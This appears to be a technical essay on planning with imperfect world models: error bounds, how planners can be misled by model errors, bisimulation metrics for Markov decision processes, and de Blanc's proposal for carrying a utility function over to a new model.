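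Suppose a robot can choose among 100 routes, each with a constant output equal to its reward. Routes 1 to 99 give 0.5, which the model predicts exactly. Route 100 gives 0, but the model predicts 1. The planner chooses route 100 because of this error. It expects a total of 20 and earns nothing, while any other route would have earned 10. This happens even though the model's average error across the routes is 0.01, which seems to put a value of only 0.2 at risk.

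Testing the model on the robot's current behaviour does not help either. If the robot has always used route 1, the model has been right every time. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for learned world models, which predict the consequences of an agent's actions. The difference between a policy's true and predicted value equals the sum of the model's one-step errors over the states and actions that the policy visits in the real world, with each error weighted by its effect on the predicted value. Data from the old policy therefore measure only that policy's error. The paper's bound on the loss from planning with the model has two error terms, one for the chosen policy and one for the policy with the largest error.

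Errors can also reverse the order of two plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If policies may change over time, any two models whose rankings differ at all are exploitable, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. Low prediction error does not prevent this. Zhu and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the order of two actions with nearly equal values.

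Approximate simulation cannot prevent such reversals either, but it limits how much value they can lose. Suppose plan p has a higher value than plan q in the concrete system but a lower value in the abstract system. Each plan's value differs by at most Lε/(1 − γ) between the two systems, so p can be better than q by at most 2Lε/(1 − γ) in the concrete system. A small ε allows reversals only between plans of similar value. A planner who wants to be sure that a new plan improves on the old one can require a predicted advantage of more than 2Lε/(1 − γ).

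Zhu and colleagues use a rule of this kind, in which the agent adopts a proposed change only if the predicted gain exceeds a bound on the model's error for that comparison. They tested it on language models that call software tools. On one benchmark, always acting on the world model's forecasts reduced a small Llama model's success rate from 69% to 23%, while the rule raised it to 78%. On another, always acting on the forecasts made little difference (67% against 65%).

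The worst-case definition of ε covers every plan, including any that nobody considered when testing the model, but it also lets a single bad state determine ε for the whole model. In the route example, ε is 1 and the bound on the loss is 40, twice the largest possible value. These figures correctly show that the model is unsafe for unrestricted planning, but they don't show that it is exact on 99 routes.

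A simulation function can recover this information because it gives each pair of states its own bound. The planner can subtract from each plan's predicted value the largest error possible for that plan. Route 100 then scores 20 − 20 = 0 and the others score 10, so the planner does not choose it. More generally, let e(p) bound the error for plan p, and let the planner choose the plan with the highest predicted value minus e(p). The chosen plan has a true value of at least this difference, which is at least as large as the difference for the truly best plan p*. Since the predicted value of p* is at most e(p*) below its true value, the loss is at most 2e(p*). Large errors elsewhere in the model do not increase this bound. Finding e is difficult because a valid bound must also cover states that nobody has visited.

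A planner with an imperfect model can still predict values accurately. In 30 test episodes, ten for each of three training runs, *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual values on a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing itself up. The paper attributes this to planning only a few steps ahead and replanning at every step. The bound on the value gap over N undiscounted steps is N·Lε, so a short horizon keeps it small, and each new plan starts from the measured state. But this was a single task, and the paper acknowledges that models for other tasks may be less accurate.

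### Distances built from the reward

For Markov decision processes, researchers have put the reward into the distance itself. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between two states s and s' as the solution of

d(s, s') = max over actions a of ( (1 − γ)·|r(s, a) − r(s', a)| + γ·K(s, s', a) ).

K is the smallest average distance between the two next states over all couplings. This choice of weights is one of a family, and the experiments use it. The optimal values of two states s and s' differ by at most d(s, s')/(1 − γ).

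This distance adds up differences over time, while a branching distance keeps only the largest. Suppose the rewards from two states differ by 0.2 now and never again. With γ = 0.95, d is 0.01, which bounds the difference in values by 0.2. Approximate simulation with the reward as output gives ε = 0.2 and a bound of 4. The branching distance is better for safety, because a reward gap of 1 that occurs once, 60 steps from now, adds only about 0.002 to d, even if it means that a reactor overheats. The relation with ε also works for every reward with a known Lipschitz constant on the outputs, while d must be recomputed for each new reward.

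Ferns and colleagues use d to merge similar states into a smaller process. If every state in a cluster is within ε of one chosen state, the optimal value of the cluster differs from that of any member by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.95 this is 800ε, so guaranteeing an error of at most 4 requires ε ≤ 0.005. On a test problem with 25 grid squares, a sharper version of the bound rose and fell with the true error but became looser as γ increased. They extend the distance to continuous states in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012).

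The formula compares the same action in both states, which can make equivalent states look different. In two mirror-image rooms, for example, "left" in one room has the effect of "right" in the other. A later version, the lax bisimulation metric, allows an action in one state to be matched with a different action in the other, much as an interface translates one system's input into another's. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, describe these distances as a game like the one for bisimulation. In their game, the responder also chooses a coupling of the next states, and the challenger collects the difference between the two rewards at each step. Without discounting, the total can be infinite, as when the rewards differ by 0.1 forever. They construct one-directional versions that stay finite for a broad class of processes, and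 show that their distances still bound the difference in optimal total reward.

### A utility function for a new model

These bounds all assume that the goal refers to outputs that both systems share. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that has a utility function on the states of its old model and then adopts a new model with different states. It proposes finding a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and giving each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to. A computer searches for φ and a map in the opposite direction such that translating a state, predicting one step in the other model and translating back gives nearly the same result as predicting directly. The maps must also preserve the predicted sensor readings. The search scores maps by the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences,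 which measure how much two probability distributions differ, across all these predictions. In the paper's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four positions and learns that the corridor has five. The best of ten searches mapped the ends to the ends and the middle position to the two old middle positions with about equal probability, so the right end kept utility 1 and all other positions had 0. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for finite models, can stop at a solution that is only locally best, and takes too much computation for large models.

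De Blanc's criterion scores only single steps, whose errors can accumulate. An approximate bisimulation would add a guarantee about whole plans. Let the output be the position as a fraction of the corridor's length. Starting from the left end, the two corridors are approximately bisimilar with precision 0.25. The outputs can reach this gap after three moves to the right, when the agent is at the end of the old corridor but one position short in the new one. For a utility equal to this fraction, with γ = 0.95, the values of any sequence of moves in the two models differ by at most 5 out of 20. But the agent's actual utility jumps from 0 to 1 at the last position, so L is 4 in the new corridor and the bound is 20, which is the full range of values and guarantees nothing. Someone also has to choose outputs that describe both corridors and capture what the goal was about. If the old utility refers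 to something with no counterpart in the new model, there is no output to compare, and a small ε for the remaining outputs does not determine what the utility should be.
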